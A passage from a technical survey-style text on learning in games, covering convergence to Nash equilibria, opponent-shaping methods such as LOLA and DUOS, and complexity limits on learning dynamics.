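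Their algorithm adds up how much each player could gain by switching to its best response. This total is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. One randomly chosen player moves at a time, and a correction to its gradient keeps the expected total from rising. The total usually shrinks geometrically. In one of their examples the equilibrium is a strict saddle, and the algorithm converges to it while the uncorrected version does not.

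This is a strong result, but a leader would not want it. The correction makes each player account for how its choice affects the others' losses, and in the duopoly it leads to (4, 4). Chao and Etesami tested the correction on markets of this kind, where it converged faster than the two methods they compared it with.

Learning can fail to settle in standard settings. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) proves convergence under a stability condition, but finds persistent oscillations in a case where the only equilibrium is locally unstable.

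Games with finitely many actions always have a Nash equilibrium if players can randomise, so they avoid the Impossible Market's problem. But *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that for some finite games no learning dynamics converge to the set of Nash equilibria. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras point out that this proof uses an exceptional game and a demanding definition of convergence. All other finite two-player games have dynamics that converge to the set. The simplest move straight towards one chosen equilibrium, but the players would have to compute that equilibrium first.

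Biggar and colleagues therefore conjecture that the obstacle is computational. If players could always work out their next step efficiently and were sure to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, then Nash equilibria could be computed efficiently, which most computer scientists doubt. The steps of LOLA, SOS and LookAhead take little computation in small matrix games. If the conjecture is right and Nash equilibria can't be computed efficiently, none of these methods can reach one from every starting point in every finite game.

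Most new work on shaping is about questions other than convergence. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends LOLA to opponents that update beliefs instead of parameters. The theorem connecting the two methods gives a formula for the shaper's gradient but does not show whether the players converge.

DUOS, the learned update rule in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, is trained for its average payoff over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates rather than for convergence, so that it adapts quickly and doesn't get worse later. This criterion fits a leader better than a theorem about fixed points does, because it measures the leader's payoff whether or not play converges. DUOS ranked first among the entrants in a tournament of shaping methods, both overall and in self-play. The self-play result should be read with some caution, because two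 copies training against each other each receive credit for the pair's average payoff, which partly builds cooperation into the objective.
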